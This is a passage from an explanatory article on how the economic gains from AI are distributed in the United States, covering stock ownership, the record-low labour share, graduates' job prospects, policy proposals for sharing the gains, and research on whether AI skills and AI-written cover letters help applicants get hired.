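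How widely Americans share in these gains depends on who owns stock. Only 28% of Blue Rose's respondents said they owned stocks or bonds, but that is probably too low, since people often forget what is in their retirement accounts. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances found that 58% of families owned shares directly or through funds. But the richest tenth of households own around nine-tenths of household stock, according to the Federal Reserve's wealth statistics.

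The gains from AI also go to investors outside technology, such as a retired dentist with a large index fund. How much they gain depends on how much they own. If a fund rises by 20%, someone with $5,000 in it gains $1,000 and someone with $5 million gains $1 million. Founders and early employees can still gain far more than any outside investor, because they got their shares when the company was worth little.

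New graduates are badly placed to benefit. Most have had no chance to build up a retirement account, so they missed the rise in share prices so far. Those who start saving now have to buy at the higher prices.

### What workers have lost

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. For businesses outside farming, it was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

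A second official measure is pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that this share was 49.6% in the same quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

The labor share began falling long before generative AI. In the table, the early 2000 figure comes from Popular Information (2026), the 2025 figure from Fortune (2026), and the second-quarter 2026 figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026).

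| Quarter | Labour share of business output |
|---|---|
| Q1 2000 | 63.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 53.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 52.8% |
| Q3 2026 | 52.7% |

About ten of the eleven points had been lost by autumn 2025. GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation, which moved relatively well-paid work abroad. Those forces can't explain why the fall sped up, from an average of 0.4 points a year to 1.1 points in the latest year, unless they suddenly got stronger. AI is one possible explanation, but one year is a short period, and the bureau revises its figures. It first put the share for early 2026 at 54.1%, the figure Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) used, and later lowered it to 53.7%.

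A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. The labour share can be written as:

labour share = hourly pay / (output per hour × price of output)

Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay (including benefits) rose by 4.2%, output per hour by 2.4% and consumer prices by about 3.5%. If businesses' own prices rose as fast as consumer prices, the labour share fell by about 1.7%, or nearly one percentage point. Hourly pay still rose by 0.7% after inflation.

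Workers have therefore missed out on growth more than they have lost income. Even the small gain is recent, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in August that hourly pay after inflation was 0.1% lower than a year earlier. Both figures are averages, so large raises for a few highly paid people can push them up, and a typical worker may have done worse.

If the labour share had stayed at its 2025 level and output had been the same, pay would be about 2% higher, or roughly $1,250 a year for someone earning $60,000. At the share of early 2000, pay would be about 21% higher. Older changes have therefore cost workers much more than anything AI has done so far.

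The productivity figures are also weak evidence that AI has transformed the economy. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Since the end of 2019, however, it has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. If AI were already replacing a lot of labour, companies should be producing much more per hour worked.

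The labour share also doesn't measure exactly what the students fear, because it divides income between workers and owners, not between technology and the rest of the economy. Labour income includes an AI engineer's multimillion-dollar salary, but only the part of a small restaurant owner's profit that statisticians treat as pay for the owner's own work.

### Graduates compared with other workers

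The evidence that graduates are doing worse is stronger for jobs than for pay. The payroll study found fewer young people working in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no obvious effect on starting salaries.

Graduates' average pay can fall even if no employer lowers a salary. Suppose that of every 100 graduates in the labour force, 55 have jobs that need a degree and earn $60,000, 40 have other jobs and earn $40,000, and five are unemployed. If five graduates moved from the first group to the second, workers' average pay would fall by only 2%, from about $51,600 to $50,500, but those five would each lose a third of their pay.

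Starting salaries alone would miss this loss, since the people who didn't get the better jobs don't appear in the figures for those jobs.

If AI mainly hurts office workers with degrees, it could make wages more equal. An electrician's pay might catch up with a junior analyst's, while shareholders' incomes grow faster than either. A politics graduate might understandably feel that the rich were taking everything, but some workers without degrees would be better off.

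### Evidence that the gains could spread

AI users already get some benefits that don't appear in wages or profits. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% of Americans had used AI to research something they were curious about and 20% had used it for medical advice. Basic versions of the main chatbots are free, so someone who can't afford a tutor can still get help with algebra. GDP doesn't include the value of that help to the user.

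However, richer people use AI more. Quinnipiac found that 38% of people in households earning less than $50,000 had never used it, compared with 7% in households earning more than $200,000. Among people with jobs, 11% of the poorer group and 62% of the richer group used AI at work. This partly reflects the kinds of jobs they have, since a cleaner has less use for a chatbot than a lawyer. Cheap access alone therefore won't spread the gains evenly.

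Studies of people at work give the optimists their best evidence. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as a software company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14% on average, with a gain of 34% for new and low-skilled agents and close to zero for the most experienced. It was trained on past conversations, so it could pass on the best agents' methods to beginners.

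Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar pattern in an experiment, also published in 2023, with 453 college-educated professionals. Each participant did writing tasks from their own line of work, and a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT. Those who used it took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% better. The gap between strong and weak writers also narrowed.

These results should encourage graduates who have a job, because AI can help them catch up with experienced colleagues. But both studies measured output rather than income, and an employer can keep the benefit of higher output, as the owners of the invented firm did. Beginners also gain nothing from an assistant if the company stops hiring them. And the studies used early AI systems that helped people with their work, while the agents of 2026 can do much more of it alone.

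Building data centers has helped workers outside technology, such as electricians and pipefitters. Goldman Sachs estimates that it has added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022, which is a large gain for those trades but only about 0.2% of American employment. Most of those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and a new graduate would usually need years of training to get a skilled one.

Local opposition could limit even these gains. In Quinnipiac's poll, 65% of adults and 74% of Gen Z opposed an AI data center in their community. Most opponents mentioned electricity costs, while 77% of supporters mentioned jobs. The Verge reported in May that developers had dropped or delayed nearly half of all proposed data center projects that year. So young people who want AI's gains to spread are more likely than older people to oppose the projects that currently employ the most manual workers,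 though they may reasonably think the environmental harm is too great.

### Proposals for sharing the gains

The columnist Michelle Goldberg, quoted by Semafor (2026), argued that the United States lacks "the political infrastructure" to distribute AI's benefits to the public. Congress had not adopted any of the main proposals for doing so by early December 2026, although some of them are popular.

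Senator Bernie Sanders backs a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. The public would gain if the companies became enormously valuable, whether or not anyone could prove that they had taken jobs. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten Americans supported the proposal in a June survey by the research firm Verasight, and 64% did when told that Sanders backed it.

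The payments might be modest at first. If the companies covered were worth $6 trillion, a figure chosen for illustration, the fund would own $3 trillion. Paying out 3% of that a year would give each American about $265.

The chief objection is that the government would take half of a company from its existing shareholders, who include ordinary people with retirement funds. Companies would almost certainly challenge this in court. The government would also profit from the companies it is supposed to regulate, which might make it reluctant to restrict a dangerous but profitable product.

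In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a tax, perhaps 3% of revenue, on the money AI companies earn when people use their models, with the government redistributing the proceeds. The tax would raise little until the industry was much bigger. On a hypothetical $200 billion of revenue, it would bring in $6 billion, or less than $40 per American worker.

A higher rate would raise more, but AI companies could pass the cost on to customers, including schools and small businesses, which could discourage harmless uses of AI. Taxing profits and investment gains from any source avoids the need to define what counts as AI. It also covers investors outside technology, such as a dentist who owns an index fund. The usual objection to such taxes is that they discourage investment and encourage companies to move their profits abroad.

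**Wage insurance** pays people part of the difference when they lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The federal government used to offer it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It covered half of the pay cut, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $44,000 a year would have lost $32,000 over that time and received the $10,000 maximum. The program stopped taking new groups of workers in 2022, when its legal authority lapsed.

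Wage insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI would require proof that AI caused the loss, which is hard to establish because companies' own explanations are unreliable. Covering every job loss would avoid this problem but cost far more. Neither version would help the graduates who feel most threatened, because someone who has never had a full-time job has no earlier salary to insure.

**Help with changing careers.** Fortune (2026) reports that in a Milken Institute-Harris Poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to start preparing workforce transition programs now, and 68% felt they were dealing with AI's arrival entirely alone. Among business leaders, 88% said individual companies couldn't prepare workers for AI by themselves. Unlike wage insurance, such programs could include people looking for a first job.

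But training works only if people train for jobs that will exist, as many computer science graduates had found. Maitraye Das, the Northeastern University computer scientist, told Rogelberg that universities and other authorities on AI had done a poor job of identifying the work AI will create.

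## Does learning to use AI help a graduate get hired?

Learning to use AI probably gives a graduate a modest advantage over similar applicants who haven't learned, though the evidence for new graduates is thin. It helps a graduating class as a whole much less, because the advantage disappears once the other applicants have learned too.

### The case for the speakers' advice

Scott Borchetta told the graduates in Tennessee to deal with AI, then added, "Make it work for you." Eric Schmidt told his audience they could now direct teams of AI agents. Jensen Huang warned that AI probably won't replace you, "but someone using AI better than you might", according to Axios.

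There is a good case for this advice. An employer choosing between two similar applicants has reason to prefer the one who gets more done. The main chatbots have free versions, so a graduate can learn to use them for little or no money. One graduate's refusal to use them won't slow the technology down. Beginners may have the most to gain, since an AI assistant helped new customer-support workers far more than experienced ones. If Schmidt is right about AI agents, a graduate can also finish a project that used to need several people, then show it to employers or sell it.

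Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a more careful case in his 10 June essay, *AI, jobs, and the next generation* (2026). He calls the graduates' reaction "a powerful wake-up call for the tech sector". He thinks companies should take notice when young people complain about new technology, because they are usually the first to adopt it. He had just visited Princeton, where graduates wore jackets labelled "100 percent human" after students petitioned against a design made with AI.

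Smith attributes the weak job market to AI automating entry-level tasks, technology companies cutting staff to pay for AI, earlier over-hiring, trade tensions and geopolitical uncertainty. But he expects AI to take about 25 years to transform the economy, because people and organisations change slowly.

Smith's practical advice comes from two colleagues at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. They suggest sorting the tasks in your job into those AI can do, those you can do with AI and those only people can do. Someone whose tasks are nearly all in the first group should consider another kind of job, but Smith thinks most people's tasks are in the second. He tells students to master a field that fascinates them and learn enough about AI to apply that expertise better.

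This advice is more useful than "Deal with it", but it addresses only one of the causes Smith lists, the automation of entry-level tasks. Knowing how to use AI won't get a graduate a job at a company that has spent its salary budget on data centers. The advice is also less urgent on his timetable, because if AI takes 25 years to spread, many employers don't yet need beginners who are good at it.

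The Next Web's *Microsoft's president responds to the AI backlash with a 3,000-word essay* (2026) criticized Smith for offering "zero policy changes" and telling graduates to adapt. The criticism is fair, since he doesn't promise that Microsoft will hire or train more of them. TechSpot's *Microsoft president says AI backlash at graduation events should be wake-up call* notes that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had predicted that AI would take most white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months. That prediction conflicts with Smith's view of how fast the change will happen.

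In a later interview with Axios, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026), Smith criticised technology leaders for grandiose warnings and said, "Nobody knows for sure, but let's not panic."

### What employers ask for

Sami Wargo, the Marquette graduate, kept reading job descriptions that asked her to "collaborate with AI", which most of her classes had banned. Estimates of how common such requests are vary by source.

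NACE's *Demand for AI Skills in Entry-level Jobs Nearly Triples Since Fall 2025* reports that employers said 35% of their entry-level jobs required AI skills in the spring of 2026, up from the 13.3% that NACE (2025) reported the previous autumn. Both surveys covered fewer than 200 employers, and the spring one added companies that weren't NACE members, so some of the increase may come from a change in who answered.

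Only 16.5% of entry-level job descriptions mentioned AI skills in the spring, about half the share of jobs that supposedly required them. Applicants therefore can't rely on the description to find out whether a job requires AI skills.

The student job site Handshake found AI mentioned far less often, in 4.2% of its full-time entry-level postings and 10.3% of its internships, according to Particle.news' *AI Mentions Soar in Entry-Level Postings as Students Rethink Majors*. The full-time share had nearly doubled in a year. It was about 32% in technology but only 5.5% in media and marketing, Wargo's field. At that rate, one or two of the 30 jobs she applied for would have mentioned AI, so her experience may not have been typical.

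Only 44 employers answered when NACE asked what AI skills they wanted. About three-quarters wanted people who could choose the right tool for a task, and nearly as many wanted people who could write effective prompts. More than half wanted each of two other skills, checking and revising AI's output and building AI tools. A student could learn the basics of the first two skills without a course, but checking AI's output requires knowing the subject, which supports Smith's advice to master a field.

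Some employers require AI skills. Semafor reports that Chris Peterson, who runs the consumer-goods company Newell Brands, said the company had stopped hiring people who aren't "AI-proficient or AI-fluent". Neither term has an agreed meaning, so applicants can't easily tell whether they qualify.

Newell is unusual. In NACE's *Job Outlook* (2026), 28% of employers said they were looking for candidates with AI skills and 43% said they weren't. Only 18% rated AI skills as very or extremely important in a graduate, the lowest share for any of eight skills. More than 90% rated communication, teamwork and critical thinking that highly.

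In *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most*, Marken and Malek Ash (2026) report that two in three employers say AI has changed what they want from entry-level recruits. The consulting firm PwC analysed more than a billion job postings and found that entry-level jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI increasingly ask for skills associated with senior staff. Fortune (2026) writes that AI is turning the entry-level job "into something entry-level workers can't get". If so, a graduate can be good with AI and still lack the experience that employers want.

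### What students learn about AI

In NACE's *Ready or Reluctant?* (2026), half of graduating seniors said they weren't building AI skills, and 31% thought such skills would have little or no importance in their careers. Yet Handshake found that 85% of seniors use AI tools. Many students apparently use AI without thinking of it as a skill, or without learning to use it for work.

Colleges are partly responsible. Only 28% of the seniors in Handshake's survey said their courses had meaningfully included AI, and 58% said they needed stronger AI skills for work. These figures support Wargo and Olivia Malone's complaints about how their universities treated AI.

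Banning AI in some classes is still reasonable, because a student who has a chatbot write every essay may never learn enough to notice the chatbot's mistakes. But a college could ban AI in introductory courses and still teach students to use it in their field before they graduate, since commencement is too late to first tell them to embrace it.

### Do AI skills win interviews?

Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, showed pairs of invented résumés to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States. The participants chose which candidate they would interview for a job as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer. Listing AI skills made a candidate about 8 to 15 percentage points more likely to be chosen.

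Certificates generally added little beyond claiming the skills, except for office assistants without a degree, whose chances rose by up to 25 points with a university certificate. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the research, and one of the certificates came from LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, so the funder had no obvious reason to want certificates to perform poorly.

The gain was smaller for graphic designers, and the people hiring them were more worried about AI's effect on creative work. The speakers' advice may therefore have been least useful to the film, animation and media graduates who booed it. Recruiters who often used AI themselves rewarded AI skills much more than other recruiters did.

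The experiment probably overstates the benefit to new graduates. The recruiters weren't hiring anyone, so a bad choice had no consequences for them. Even the younger candidates were about 32, and those applying for office jobs had three to five years' experience.

A test with real employers found a much smaller effect. For *Do AI skills improve employment chances?*, Danilov, Firpo and Niemann (2024) sent applications to 1,185 entry-level job advertisements in Britain and listed AI skills on a random half of the résumés. Of the applications with AI skills, 8.8% led to an interview invitation, compared with 7.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

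AI skills seemed to help in marketing, where 16% of applicants with them got an interview, compared with 7% of those without. In IT, 5% of applicants with AI skills got an interview, compared with 10% of those without. Neither gap is reliable, because each field had only about 100 applications with AI skills and 100 without.

Danilov and her co-authors sent the applications in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the AI skills on the résumés included machine learning and IBM's Watson software. Employers may value AI skills more now. But they also showed the résumés to 771 people with hiring experience, who expected the candidates with AI skills to get more interviews. Real employers had shown no clear preference for these candidates, which is a reason to discount the newer experiment too.

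The evidence on pay is also inconclusive. Postings that require AI skills advertise about 20% higher wages than comparable ones, according to research that Stephany and colleagues cite. But companies that ask for AI skills may pay more in general, and the figure isn't specific to beginners.

### One applicant and a whole class

Even if AI skills are as useful as the speakers hope, they can improve a graduate's chances of being hired without increasing the number of graduates who are hired. Suppose 100 graduates apply for 50 jobs, and those who can use AI are twice as likely to be hired as those who can't. If all 100 learn to use AI, 50 of them will still not get one of these jobs.

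| Graduates who learn AI | Chance of a job with AI skills | Chance without them | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 50 |
| 10 | 91% | 45% | 50 |
| 50 | 67% | 33% | 50 |
| 90 | 53% | 26% | 50 |
| 100 | 50% | – | 50 |

The first ten graduates to learn to use AI do very well. Once 90 have learned, they are barely better off than if nobody had, but the ten who refused have only half their original chance of getting a job. Each graduate therefore has a reason to learn however many others have, but if all of them do, the same number get jobs as before.

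Huang's warning describes this competition. If someone who uses AI better takes your job, the number of jobs hasn't changed. His advice can be right for a graduate deciding what to do next week, even if the graduates are right that it doesn't solve their problem.

The résumé experiment can't show whether AI skills create openings, because the recruiters had to choose exactly one candidate from each pair. Even if every candidate had listed AI skills, the recruiters would have offered the same number of interviews.

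### When the number of jobs would grow

The number of jobs can change, and Smith's optimism depends on it growing. He says that when spreadsheets automated calculation, people built more sophisticated financial models instead of doing less maths. Whether the same happens with AI depends on how much more work customers want when the work gets cheaper.

Suppose a firm has ten junior employees who each write 100 reports a year, and AI skills let each write 125. The firm now needs only eight people to write its current 1,000 reports. It will need more than ten only if orders rise above 1,250 a year.

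Lower prices could bring in those orders. If wages are half the firm's costs, the cost of a report falls by about 10%, not counting the AI. A 10% price cut would then have to increase orders by more than 25%. That could happen if many small businesses want market research but can't quite afford it. It is less likely for auditing, one of the kinds of work Cloudflare cut.

AI skills could also create jobs by making beginners worth hiring. A manager may leave a position empty if a trainee would take up more of the senior staff's time than the trainee's work would save. If AI lets the trainee do useful work sooner, the manager may fill the position.

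Some graduates could create their own jobs, and Schmidt's teams of agents would help most there. Theodore Skondras, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied to the startup program Y Combinator with a project to make payments between AI agents more trustworthy. Semafor reports that the number of LinkedIn users calling themselves founders has tripled since 2022. But anyone can add "founder" to a profile, so the figure doesn't show how many of these businesses pay a salary.

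New work may also come too late for the people who need it. Smith compares AI to the camera, which led painters to new styles such as Impressionism. He acknowledges that portrait painting declined at first, and he dates the camera to 1838 and the Impressionists to the 1870s. By those dates, an artist who had just trained as a portrait painter when the camera appeared would have waited more than 30 years for Impressionism.

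### How AI changed applying for jobs

AI has made it easy to write an application for a particular job, which makes the application less useful to employers. A tailored cover letter used to take effort, and people who were well suited to a job were more willing to make that effort. Employers could therefore learn something about applicants from the letter, which economists call a signal.

Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would do a job well. Before AI, 14 of those 20 write a tailored letter, and so do 16 of the other 80. An employer who interviews only those 30 finds that 47% are good. With AI, 19 of the good applicants and 72 of the others send tailored letters. The employer now has 91 people to interview, and only 21% are good, hardly better than choosing at random.

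In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found a similar change on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a short written proposal and a price. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal in a large sample fitted its job, with extra weight on tailoring.

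| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Average proposal score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as a better proposal | $26 | $15 |

The later figures for time, scores and price cuts come from March to July 2024. A "better proposal" scored one standard deviation higher. Before ChatGPT, such a proposal improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs that paid $30 to $250. Employers later gave better proposals much less weight.

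They had good reason to. In the earlier period, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a better one, and better proposals predicted who would complete the job successfully. Later, better proposals no longer predicted this. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, higher-scoring ones tended to come from people who had spent less time on them.

The share of jobs that led to a hire fell by only about 3%, even though applications per job had doubled, so each application was less than half as likely to succeed as before. As in the example of the 100 graduates, people competed harder for roughly the same number of jobs.

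Galdin and Silbert then modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it without written proposals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because freelancers had to compete more on price. The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers still gave some weight to proposals in 2024.

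The figures don't apply directly to graduate jobs. Freelancers on the site compete worldwide on price, often for a few hours' work, while most graduates apply for longer-term jobs and have interviews. But a company that gets hundreds of polished cover letters has much the same problem.

Evidence on whether AI helps applicants is mixed. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that freelancers with access to the same site's AI writing tool wrote more tailored letters and got more replies from employers. Weaker writers' letters improved the most. Only a minority of applications used the tool, so these freelancers may have benefited from having it before others did.

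*Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters but didn't win applicants more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that recruiters cared little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people. A graduate who writes well may therefore do better writing the letter without AI, as long as the recruiter can tell it wasn't written by AI.

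AI can make job applications less informative, but the economist Bo Cowgill argues that under some conditions it can also reveal skill more clearly, according to Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. For example, if the best candidates also get the most out of AI, their applications will stand out more. This is more likely with working software than with a cover letter, which a chatbot can make presentable for almost anyone.

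According to NACE, 46% of graduating seniors used AI in their job search. Some may have been caught, since 43% of employers in its spring survey said they had detected AI-generated applications. Only a fifth used detection software, so many probably relied on their own judgement and could wrongly penalise applicants who just write formally.

Employers who learn less from cover letters will probably rely more on internships, recommendations and tests. NACE found that 59% of employers preferred résumés that list specific skills with examples, while 16% preferred specific skills without examples. A graduate who has learned to use AI therefore gains more from listing a project that an interviewer can ask about than from writing "AI-fluent". Graduates without an internship or a contact at the company are worse off, because a careful letter was one of the few ways they could stand out.
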